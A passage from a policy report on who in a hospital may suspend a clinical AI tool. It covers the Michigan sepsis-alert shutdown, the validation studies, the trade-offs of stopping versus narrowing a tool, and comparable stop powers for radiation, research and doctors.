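- monitoring and evaluating tools
- transparency, education and training

The certification assesses the organisation and does not approve individual tools. A certified hospital can still use a bad sepsis score, although it should be more likely to find out. According to an interview in Healthcare Dive, the programme also checks for a register of the AI products in use and a way to track changes to them. A register helps in an emergency because an analyst has to know the hospital has a tool before stopping it.

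Healthcare Innovation's short article does not mention a requirement that someone be able to suspend a tool, but the standards could still include one under governance or monitoring.

Hackensack Meridian Health, a large health network in New Jersey, was the first network to earn the certification. It announced this in July 2026 in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). The review covered how the network manages safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports the network's statement that every tool "gets traced like a hospital survey".

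In an ordinary survey, inspectors often follow one patient's path through the hospital and question the staff involved. They could test pause authority the same way. They could pick a tool from the register, go to a ward where staff use it, and ask a nurse whom she would call if it failed at night. They could then phone that person and ask whether he is allowed to suspend the tool. Inspectors would learn more from this than from a policy document, and it would take less than an hour.

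URAC, a US accreditor that competes with the Joint Commission in this field, offers an accreditation for AI in health care. A HIT Consultant article about it (2025) emphasises evaluating tools before they reach patients, comparing them by a consistent benchmark and building internal governance.

Voluntary programmes can gain some legal force indirectly. Baker Donelson suggests that certification could serve as evidence of responsible practice in a lawsuit, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny. A patient's lawyer might argue that a reasonable hospital would have followed the Joint Commission's guidance on monitoring. The lawyer would find it harder to use the guidance to fault a hospital for having nobody on call with the power to suspend a tool, because its sections on governance and monitoring do not recommend having such a person.

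Baker Donelson's own advice goes a little further than the guidance. The firm recommends contracts that let hospitals pause a tool or revert to an earlier version, with criteria for reverting tools that directly affect care. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide also includes fail-safe requirements for clinical AI among its controls. Both are recommendations, so a hospital has to negotiate these terms with its vendor.

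| Rule or programme | What it requires about stopping | Binding on hospitals? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Overseers can interrupt a high-risk system | No, it binds vendors | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers have the necessary authority | Yes, for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The hospital suspends a tool that may present a risk | Yes, for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
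| DCB0160, England | A clinical safety officer oversees hazards; no express power to suspend | Yes, for NHS organisations | 2018 version |
| 45 CFR 92.210, US | The hospital reduces the risk of discrimination; suspension is one option | Yes, with federal funding | May 2025 |
| M-25-21, US | The agency stops high-impact AI that lacks the safeguards | Only federal hospitals, such as those for veterans | April 2026 |
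| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Monitoring and reports to leaders; no named person to suspend | No | September 2025 |
| CHAI playbooks | Decision rights and criteria for retirement; authority to suspend unconfirmed | No | May 2026 |
| Joint Commission certification | Governance and monitoring; authority to suspend unconfirmed | No | June 2026 |

### What the law leaves open

Perez argues that a stop button is of little use until someone has decided who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts. None of the forty instruments in the survey gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may return. After a hospital suspends its summariser, someone has to save the logs before the vendor deletes them, and someone has to decide whether the vendor's repair is good enough. If no rule assigns the decision about the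 repair, the department that most wants the tool back may make it.

Perez also examined about 1,400 incidents of AI harm from many fields. Two language models from different companies coded each incident under a protocol fixed in advance. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis involved no stop. This share may overstate how often people fail to stop AI, because a tool stopped before it does any harm is less likely to be recorded as an incident.

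The reasons for not stopping are more relevant to hospitals. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Risk scores and summarisers supply information, and analysts generally know how to turn them off, so for these tools a hospital mainly needs to settle who may give the order. An agent with calls already scheduled could be harder to stop, even with a signed order. None of this was measured in hospitals, and language models may have misjudged some of the cases.

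A government or vendor can also stop a tool without asking the hospital. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, Perez reports, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A hospital whose summariser ran on Fable 5 would have had to use its fallback for more than two weeks, no matter how well the summariser worked or who in the hospital had the authority to pause it.

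People who have the right to stop something may not use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button without permission. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Hospital staff, unlike passengers, are trained to respond to emergencies, but a nurse who has never suspended a sepsis tool may also hesitate. Hospitals that give nurses this authority should let them practise using it.

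## When have hospitals stopped a tool, and when should they?

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. No law on AI required it to do so. The shutdown is probably the best-documented case of a hospital suspending a clinical AI tool for safety, although most of what is known about it comes from people who worked there.

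### Michigan's sepsis alerts

The first version of Epic's sepsis model alerted staff at Michigan when a patient's score reached 6 out of 100. In spring 2020 the hospital cancelled planned operations and began admitting patients with COVID-19. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, said nurses were reporting alerts "at levels that felt untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

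Singh also co-wrote *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine that explains the decision. The letter describes the case as an extreme example of "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the patients it now scores. Dataset shift is one cause of drift. Before the pandemic, fever was a useful clue to bacterial sepsis. Once many patients had fevers from the coronavirus, fever became a much weaker clue, but the model kept giving it the same weight.

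According to the letter, the hospital's AI governing committee, which Singh chaired, made the decision. Michigan's published charter does not give the committee the power to suspend a running tool. Either the committee relied on an understanding that the charter does not record, or different rules applied in 2020.

Wong, Cao and colleagues later examined the model's behavior in four health systems, including Michigan's, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They counted at most one alert per patient per day, using Michigan's threshold of 6.

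| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert began to rise a week before the number of alerts did, because the hospitals were emptying. An analyst who watched only the daily total would have seen nothing unusual in the first week.

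These figures do not show that the extra alerts were wrong. The letter calls Michigan's alerts "spurious", but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They note that because planned operations had been cancelled, the remaining patients were sicker on average, so more of them would have set off an alert anyway. They add that even accurate alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

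Michigan's decision was still reasonable, because nurses have limited time and an alert they cannot respond to does not help the patient. But nobody has published a comparison of how patients with sepsis fared before and after Michigan stopped the tool, so the effect on them is unknown.

### The same model since 2020

The model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an external validation on patients admitted to Michigan's own hospital in 2018 and 2019. The first version missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. It scored 0.63 for separating patients with sepsis from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. The pandemic made the tool harder to tolerate, but a return to normal conditions would not have made it perform well.

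Michigan nevertheless turned the alerts back on. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues shows that the first version was again sending live alerts before the second replaced it in about November 2024. The 2020 shutdown was therefore a suspension, despite the word "decommission" in the letter. These published accounts don't give the date of the restart or the evidence behind it.

Other hospitals also kept using the first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half the warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

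Epic released the second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hospitals train this version on their own patients. It outperformed the first at all four health systems in the 2026 validation. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

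Wong and colleagues write that they would ideally have run both versions silently at the same time, but they could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. Michigan was one of those hospitals, even though it had managed without the alerts four years earlier, during a pandemic.

### Stops reported in 2025 and 2026

Some hospitals have stopped a tool before it was in routine use. Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry, a database of cancer cases and their treatment. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the tool's accuracy had levelled off near 80%. If that means one entry in five was wrong, staff would have had to check every entry against the patient's record, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

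FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the vendor had said, according to *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review). MUSC Health in South Carolina was about to adopt a small vendor's tool for denied insurance claims but chose Epic's version instead. Stopping a tool at this stage is relatively easy because no ward relies on it yet.

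Other hospitals retired tools that were not worth keeping. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual navigator that advised patients on where to seek care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that about nine times in ten it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who had better options. The low use made it poor value, but the bad advice could also have sent patients to an emergency department unnecessarily. If thousands had used it, that fault would have been a good reason to suspend it for safety.

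Renown Health in Nevada dropped its AI fall cameras, according to *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026). The article's summary says that health systems abandoned some tools because patients ignored them and others because Epic's own features made them redundant. Emory expanded its AI fall alerts to five hospitals after a pilot reported fewer falls, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). The two products may differ, so the contrast does not show that either hospital was wrong.

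Poor results do not always end a project. Becker's Hospital Review reports that John Muir Health in California kept AI pilots despite low adoption and disappointing outcomes because the vendors were improving the tools in response to its feedback. That can be a sensible reason to keep a tool that only wastes time, but not to keep one that endangers patients.

Recent safety suspensions like Michigan's are much harder to find. The closest example is City of Hope, a cancer centre in California. It stopped using a commercial AI tool for clinical documentation over concerns about information security and privacy, then built its own. The executive who described the change did not mention any harm to patients.

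Hospitals have little reason to publicise a safety suspension, which may attract a patient's lawyer and embarrass the vendor. They risk little by telling a trade magazine that they dropped an unpopular chatbot. Michigan's case became public because the head of the committee was also a researcher, and the letter appeared fifteen months after the hospital stopped the tool.

Hospitals also do not have to report many of the failures that might lead them to stop a tool. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes Sentri7, software meant to detect missing drugs. According to a state nursing board order, it failed for months to flag a nurse's thefts at Erlanger Baroness hospital in Chattanooga. The vendor said it was still confident in the product, and one outside expert suspected user error. Hospitals do not have to disclose that they use such software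 or report its malfunctions, and this case came to light through the nurse's disciplinary record. A count of published safety suspensions would therefore greatly underestimate how often tools fail, and probably how often hospitals stop them.

### Full use, narrowing or a stop

The Michigan committee had to weigh the patients the alerts might help against the time the alerts took from everyone else. In an invented example of this comparison, a hospital admits 1,000 patients a week, 40 of them with sepsis. Its sepsis tool normally raises 80 alerts a week, of which 24 are true and 56 false. After a data fault, it raises 200 alerts a week, of which 12 are true and 188 false. The tool now finds half as many patients with sepsis and raises more than three times as many false alerts.

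Let *b* be the benefit of an average true alert and *c* the harm of a false one. The tool's weekly value is the number of true alerts times *b*, minus the number of false alerts times *c*. Stopping the tool has a value of zero because it then raises no alerts. The hospital can also limit the tool to the emergency department, where the faulty version raises 50 alerts a week, 9 of them true.

| Choice | True alerts | False alerts | Weekly value | If *b* = 10*c* | If *b* = 20*c* |
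|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, working normally | 24 | 56 | 24*b* − 56*c* | +184*c* | +424*c* |
| Full use, with the fault | 12 | 188 | 12*b* − 188*c* | −68*c* | +52*c* |
| Emergency department only, with the fault | 9 | 41 | 9*b* − 41*c* | +49*c* | +139*c* |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the benefit of a true alert is ten times the harm of a false one, *c*, the fault turns a weekly gain of 184*c* into a loss of 68*c*. Stopping the tool is better than leaving it on, but turning it off only on the wards is better still, because that removes 150 alerts, only 3 of which are true.

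If a true alert does twenty times as much good as a false one does harm (*b* = 20*c*), even the faulty tool has a net benefit of 52*c*, so stopping it entirely would be a mistake. Narrowing is still the best choice, as it is for any *b* between about 4.6 and 49 times *c*. A hospital that cannot estimate *b* precisely only has to decide whether it falls within that range.

By the same arithmetic, any group of alerts is worth having if the share of true ones is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If *b* = 10*c*, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. With the fault, 6% of alerts are true across the hospital, 18% in the emergency department and 2% on the wards.

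These figures hold only if nurses find sepsis as well after a stop as they would have if the hospital had never bought the tool. They may not if they have come to rely on it. If they miss three patients a week whom they would once have noticed, then at *b* = 10*c* the stop is worth −30*c* instead of zero, which is still better than leaving the faulty tool on everywhere, at −68*c*. If all three patients are on the wards, narrowing also loses 30*c* but remains the best choice, at +19*c*.

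If the nurses missed seven patients a week, stopping the tool would lead to a loss of 70*c*, slightly more than the 68*c* from leaving the faulty tool on. The hospital might then keep it on for a day or two while arranging manual screening. But the nurses' reliance on the tool also makes the fault more dangerous, because a nurse who waits for an alert may overlook patients the tool no longer flags. The 68*c* does not include those patients, which weakens the case for leaving the tool on.

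Choosing *b* and *c* is the hardest part. If a false alert takes ten minutes of a nurse's time and does no other harm, setting *b* = 10*c* means valuing a true alert at 100 minutes of nursing time. That is absurdly low for an alert that saves a life, but few true alerts do, since doctors have often already noticed the infection or started treatment. A false alert can also do more harm than wasting ten minutes, as when the dialysis patient in Nevada nearly received a large dose of fluid. Each false alert probably does more harm as their number grows, too, because tired staff start to ignore the true ones.

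The timing of alerts alone can change whether a hospital should stop a tool. Suppose a true alert is worth 20*c* when it comes early and nothing when it comes late. If half of the true alerts come late, as the warning times in the two county emergency departments suggest, the average true alert is worth 10*c*. The faulty tool then goes from a gain of 52*c* a week to a loss of 68*c*.

### The harm from a needless pause

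The strongest reason to hesitate before stopping a sepsis tool is that some may save lives. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. They compared patients with sepsis treated before and after its introduction, 6,217 in all. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) with the model than expected without it, a relative fall of 17%.

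The invented hospital would treat 240 patients with sepsis in six weeks. If its tool worked as well as COMPOSER, and the benefit ended as soon as the hospital turned it off, an unnecessary six-week stop would cause four or five additional deaths. The confidence interval runs from about one death to eight.

This estimate may be too high. Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall in deaths, and they had only about five months of data with the model in use. After a shutdown, nurses might also keep some of the habits they learned from the alerts. Even so, a committee that stops a tool like this without checking whether it is faulty risks patients' lives.

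A randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland tested the first version of Epic's model, which Michigan suspended. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists could see the model's warning. Patients in the second group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial was too small to measure a change in deaths reliably.

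A model that performed badly in several validations still seems to have helped patients at a hospital that sent the model's warnings to people who could act on them. To decide whether to stop a tool, a hospital therefore has to know what its own staff do after an alert, as well as the tool's published accuracy.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent trial of sepsis alerts, which used simple rules rather than a learned model. Five hospitals in Saudi Arabia introduced the alerts ward by ward, in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts, after adjustment. This is stronger evidence than the San Diego study that sepsis alerts can save lives. It also suggests that a hospital that suspends a learned model could use simple rules as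 a fallback.

Not every study has found a benefit. In 2021 Wong and colleagues wrote that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably, citing an earlier randomised evaluation. The 2026 validation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model did not measure its effect on deaths. Hundreds of hospitals use that model without knowing whether pausing it would lead to more deaths, or how many.

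The executive in charge of digital technology at Baptist Health in Jacksonville, which is separate from the South Florida system, told Becker's Hospital Review in *AI regrets?* that his hospital had been too cautious with AI. He meant that it had adopted AI too slowly, and he offered no evidence that patients had suffered. But a hospital with many untested tools would struggle to tell whether its caution was harming patients.

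### How sure should a hospital be?

A committee usually has to act before it knows whether a tool is faulty. In the example, with *b* = 10*c* and no reliance, stopping the tool for a week saves 68*c* if it is faulty and loses 184*c* if it is working. A full stop is therefore the better choice only if the chance of a fault is above 73%. Including the three missed patients raises that threshold to 85%.

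Narrowing a tool's use requires less certainty than stopping it, because if the decision is mistaken, the hospital loses only the true alerts in the places where the tool is off. Checking first can be even better if it takes only an hour and the tool is not doing serious harm in the meantime. These percentages depend on the invented figures, and a much weaker suspicion would justify stopping a summariser, which doctors can more easily do without.

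A quick check can be enough to detect a large fault. Suppose alerts at the hospital suddenly rise and a doctor reviews 20 of them. About 30% of alerts, or six of the 20, should be true if the tool is working normally, compared with 6% if it has the fault. If she finds only one true alert, that result is about 54 times more likely with the fault than without it. She may not be able to classify every patient on the day of the alert, but she can misjudge some and still tell 30% from 6%.

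This check would also have helped in spring 2020. It could have shown whether alerts rose because patients were sicker, in which case many of the alerts would be true, or because of ordinary fevers.

### Why faults take so long to show

Smaller faults are much harder to detect. Suppose the tool still raises 80 alerts a week but now catches 18 of the 40 patients with sepsis instead of 24. That is a serious decline, but a tool that was working properly would have a week at least that bad about twice a year by chance. A committee that suspended the tool after every such week would often stop a good tool.

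Gradual drift can take even longer to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and falsely flagged seven more of the 89 without it. Nobody on the unit could have noticed a change of that size from month to month.

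Outcomes also arrive late. In the 2026 validation, patients with sepsis stayed a median of 7.5 days in Michigan's hospital and 11.1 days in Oregon's. Final diagnoses usually come after discharge, so a week's accuracy figure may not be ready until two or three weeks later. The 30-day death rate takes longer because it can't be calculated until the 30 days have passed.

Deaths are also too few to guide a decision about pausing a tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate as large as the one in San Diego, a hospital would need about 4,000 patients with sepsis in each period it compared. The invented hospital would need almost two years of data with the tool and the same amount without it, so it could not use its death rate to find out promptly whether last week's update broke the tool.

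### Signals that come sooner

A hospital can count alerts on the same day. In the example, they rise from about 11 a day to about 29. If alerts come independently, a tool working normally would have a day with 28 or more less than once in 10,000 days. The hospital should track alerts as a share of patients, because a fall in admissions can hide the change, as it did in the 2020 figures. In those figures, a trigger set at a 50% rise in the share would have gone off two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, and one set at a doubling would have gone off after three weeks. The 50% trigger would also cause more false alarms in ordinary times.

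A sudden fall in alerts deserves the same attention. Staff may like a tool that has stopped working, because it no longer interrupts them. At Erlanger, according to the nursing board's order, the software failed to detect missing drugs for months. The investigation began only after colleagues noticed the nurse slurring his words.

Missing or late data can be an even earlier sign of trouble. Epic's second model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count result is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a result, so the model could not reliably warn of their sepsis. If a laboratory machine broke down and delayed blood counts, that share could grow even though the model had not changed. An analyst who tracks missing and late results could see the problem before any patient's outcome was known.

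Updates and other planned changes are easier to prepare for, because someone in the hospital knows the date. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to the record system can change the definition of a variable that a model uses. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives several examples of how much such a change can matter:

- A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the unit changed its data software, because the new software recorded the same measurements differently.
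- When US hospitals adopted a new set of diagnosis codes, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories shifted at once by more than 20%.
- Surgical ink on the skin changed the specificity of a melanoma detector, its ability to recognise harmless marks, by up to 40%.

Changes in clinical routine can have the same effect. Many models treat a doctor's order for a test as a sign that the patient may be ill. If an emergency department starts ordering that test for everyone, the risk scores can rise even though the patients are no sicker. The IT department might not hear about the change, so the head of the emergency department would have to report it.

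Staff reports are less precise than these measures but can reveal problems nobody thought to measure. Such reports led to Michigan's stop. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell staff what happened to the concerns they reported. A nurse who never hears back is less likely to report the next fault. Several similar reports from different wards should count for more than several from one person, since they are less likely to reflect a single unusual patient.

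The letter's long checklist of warning signs and remedies includes temporarily deactivating a model only for new diseases and other unexpected events. For most other problems, the remedy is to retrain, recalibrate or redesign the model. Retraining can take weeks, and the checklist does not cover whether the faulty version should keep running in the meantime. A hospital could use the weekly values in the example to decide.

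Hospitals can agree on the response to each signal before it occurs. An update that changes the model's inputs might lead to a same-day review of 20 alerts. The same review could follow if the share of patients with alerts rose by half, and the hospital could narrow the tool's use if almost none of the alerts were correct. A complete failure of the laboratory feed would justify hiding the scores immediately, without a statistical test, because a model without its data is unreliable. Hospitals would decide separately who should apply these rules.

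### What should come before a restart?

The hospital first has to know why the tool failed. If a laboratory feed broke, an analyst can repair it, rerun the model on the stored data from the faulty week and check that the number of alerts returns to about 80. If the patients changed, as in 2020, there may be nothing to repair, and the hospital has to wait for the patients to change back, retrain the model or choose a new threshold.

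A test on old data can miss a fault in the live connection, so the tool should next run in silent mode. This also gives a fairer measure of accuracy than live use, because the alerts cannot influence doctors. A live alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis counts those orders as evidence of infection. Wong and colleagues warn that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured.

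The length of the silent run depends on the fault. The invented hospital needs only a few days to confirm that the flood of false alerts has ended. To tell whether the tool again catches 60% of sepsis patients rather than 45%, it would need about 85 such patients, or two weeks of admissions plus the wait for diagnoses. A small hospital that sees four sepsis patients a week would need about five months.

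The accuracy figure also has to match the way staff use the tool. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second version near Boston. When they counted each patient's highest score before sepsis, the model scored 0.86 for separating patients with sepsis from the rest, and 14.5% of its warnings were correct. When they counted every prediction separately, those figures fell to 0.62 and 4%. The second set is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each new alert, and a vendor who presents only the first could make a poor tool look ready to return to use.

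Before restarting the tool, the hospital should test it using the same definition of sepsis and the same threshold as in the original approval. Otherwise, the hospital will not know whether the tool's performance has recovered. The test should also include results for each unit because, in the example, good results from the emergency department could hide a fault that persists on the wards.

The hospital can then bring the tool back in stages, starting where it performs best. This may be the only practical option for a small hospital, because five months in silent mode could deprive patients of useful warnings. The hospital could turn alerts back on in the emergency department after a short silent run and have a doctor review every alert for the first few weeks. The wards would keep screening patients manually until enough patients had passed through to show whether the repair had worked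 there too.

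## Which stop powers do hospitals already have for other hazards?

Hospitals had to control radioactive materials, experiments on patients and unsafe doctors long before they bought AI tools. For each of these hazards, a law or bylaw names a person or committee that can stop the work. These powers differ in what has to go wrong before they can be used, whether the people who hold them get time and money to use them, and who reviews the decision afterwards.

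### Radiation, research and laboratory tests

A US hospital that treats patients with radioactive materials must have a radiation safety officer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires the hospital to give this officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to stop unsafe operations, look for problems, start corrective action and verify that staff carry it out. The rule does not require the officer to wait for an injury or ask a committee before stopping work.

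The hospital sets out the radiation safety officer's authority in writing, and the officer accepts the job in writing. She may delegate tasks but not her authority. Hospitals that offer several kinds of radioactive treatment also need a committee to oversee the treatments. Its members must include a nurse and a manager who neither uses the materials nor serves as the officer. However, the rule does not provide for a review of each stop or protect an officer whose managers replace her after an unpopular one. State rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Title 32* repeat the clause on the officer's authority almost word for word.

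An institutional review board approves and oversees research on people. eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* lets the board suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or if a study "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". The word "associated" means the board does not have to prove that the study caused the harm. The board must give its reasons and promptly report the decision to the investigator, the institution's officials and the head of the federal department or agency concerned.

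Something can go wrong between meetings of a review board, just as it can with an AI committee. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025) lets a board chair, or the official responsible for research, stop a study alone if waiting for a meeting would endanger participants. The chair or official then reports the stop at the next meeting. The investigator may respond and must provide a plan to protect the people already enrolled. The plan matters because taking someone off an experimental treatment can also harm them.

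Restarting a suspended study is a separate decision. Under UTHealth's *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008), a review board that suspended a study because of risk can reinstate it, reinstate it with restrictions or continue the suspension. The institution's leaders have limited power to overrule the board because, as Marywood University explains, federal rules forbid officials to approve research that a board has not approved. Many hospital AI committees have no similar protection against being overruled.

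eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* requires the director of a laboratory that runs complex tests to ensure that it reports patients' results "only when the system is functioning properly". If an analyser deviates significantly from its established performance, she must also ensure that staff correct and document the problem. She must therefore stop reports from a potassium test that has begun to read too high, even if no patient has been harmed.

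The same rule helps the director notice the problem by requiring her to verify each method's accuracy, maintain quality control and enrol the laboratory in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme checks its results on test samples. She must also employ enough qualified staff. But one person may direct up to five laboratories and needs to visit each only twice a year, as long as she can be reached in between, so whoever is on duty at night has to know when to withhold a result.

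### Suspending a doctor

A doctor needs the hospital's permission, called clinical privileges, to treat patients there. The medical staff's bylaws usually provide the power to suspend privileges in an emergency. *Chang v. The Rehabilitation Hospital of the Pacific* (2019) quotes bylaws that let the medical executive committee suspend "all or any portion" of a doctor's privileges before it finishes an investigation. One ground is that immediate action is needed to reduce a substantial likelihood of imminent danger. A committee with this power could bar a surgeon from one risky operation and let her continue with the rest, much as a hospital can limit an AI tool to certain uses.

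The federal Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 shields hospitals that suspend doctors from damages if they follow fair procedures, which normally means giving notice and a hearing first. Section 11112(c), in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, allows a hospital to suspend a doctor before doing so in two cases. It may suspend the doctor for up to 14 days while it investigates whether to take action. It may also suspend the doctor immediately if waiting "may result in an imminent danger to the health of any individual", but it must then provide notice and a hearing, or another adequate procedure.

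Courts can review such suspensions. Justice Berger (2011), in *Sternberg v. Nanticoke Memorial Hospital, Inc*, considered an orthopaedic surgeon's challenge to a precautionary suspension in Delaware. Under the federal test she applied, the committee must have reasonably believed that failing to act might lead to imminent danger. A committee can pass that test even if its fears later prove unfounded, which makes it less risky to act early.

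### The drug list

A pharmacy and therapeutics committee manages the hospital's formulary, the list of drugs approved for use there. The Joint Commission made an active committee an accreditation requirement in 1965. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) describes the committee's role as partly advisory. It recommends that the medical staff bylaws set out the committee's authority, and it calls for a way to appeal the committee's decisions.

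UCSF Health's *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* limits the automated dispensing cabinets and standard order sets to formulary drugs. The committee can restrict a drug to certain prescribers, conditions or areas of the hospital. In the strictest category, nobody may order or store a drug unless the committee's chair or a designee approves it. Six to 12 months after adding a drug, the committee typically reviews how staff use it, and it can do so at other times if a safety concern arises.

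This system is better suited to restricting or retiring drugs than to stopping one overnight. UCSF's committee meets once a month, members have at least three days to vote electronically on its recommendations, and it reports to an Executive Medical Board. The charter has no emergency procedure for withdrawing a drug between meetings, although the pharmacy may well have one. Motions pass more easily than on Michigan's AI committee, where all members present must agree, because a third of UCSF's committee can carry one. With 15 voting members, five could vote to drop or add a drug.

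### "Stop the line" at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle gave everyone who works there the power to call a halt. In 2002 its executives visited Toyota's factories in Japan, where any worker who saw a defect could stop the assembly line. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, they adapted the idea so that an employee who sees a danger to a patient calls a Patient Safety Alert, and an executive drops other work to respond. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) adds that the hospital requires staff to call these alerts.

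Managers worried that health care had so many mistakes that work, once stopped, would never restart. At first they accepted only "significant" events as alerts, and they lost time arguing about which events qualified. Disputes went to Cathie Furman, the senior vice president for quality, and then to the chief executive if she was unsure. In February 2005 the hospital began accepting any concern about a patient's safety or well-being and sorting alerts by severity. About 1% were red, for life-threatening or other very serious events, and 8% were orange. The rest were yellow, for less serious concerns such as an out-of-date sandwich.

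One nurse refused to start chemotherapy because the patient had not had a required heart scan and urine test. The doctor told her to go ahead anyway. She phoned the chief of cancer services, who told the doctor that the nurse was right. When the doctor then shouted at the nurse, the chief called an alert, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. The nurse could delay the treatment, but she needed someone with authority over the doctor to uphold her decision.

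The power to stop the line does not help when nobody notices the danger or feels able to use that power. In 2003 a pharmacist misread a handwritten order for 25 milligrams of a heart drug as 75, and the error contributed to a frail patient's death. The hospital investigated and found that a ward clerk, the pharmacist and a nurse should each have stopped the line over the order's unsafe abbreviation, but none of them did.

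Usage later grew. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports the 50,000th alert in September 2014 and a record average of 879 a month by the end of that year. If 1% were still red, the hospital had about nine very serious alerts a month. Most of the others reported smaller problems, such as loose tape on a stair, so the total doesn't measure how often staff halted care. It does suggest that a hospital can let everyone raise an alert and still keep operating.

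Virginia Mason's professional liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015. This figure comes from an institute that promotes the hospital's methods, and there was no comparison hospital. Virginia Mason also made other safety changes in those years, so the alerts may explain only part of the drop. In the hospital's 2013 safety survey, 80% of answers indicated that staff speak up freely about risks to patients. *Washington health system scores high in safety and quality* reports that the larger health system Virginia Mason later joined has been adopting the approach.

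### How the powers compare

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Resources that come with it | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety officer (10 CFR 35.24) | An officer whom management appoints | Unsafe operations | Time, resources and authority | Committee oversight in larger programmes; no set review of each stop |
| Institutional review board (45 CFR 46.113) | The board; also its chair or an official at Johns Hopkins | Broken requirements or unexpected serious harm | None stated | Reasons go to the investigator, officials and agency; the board decides on a restart |
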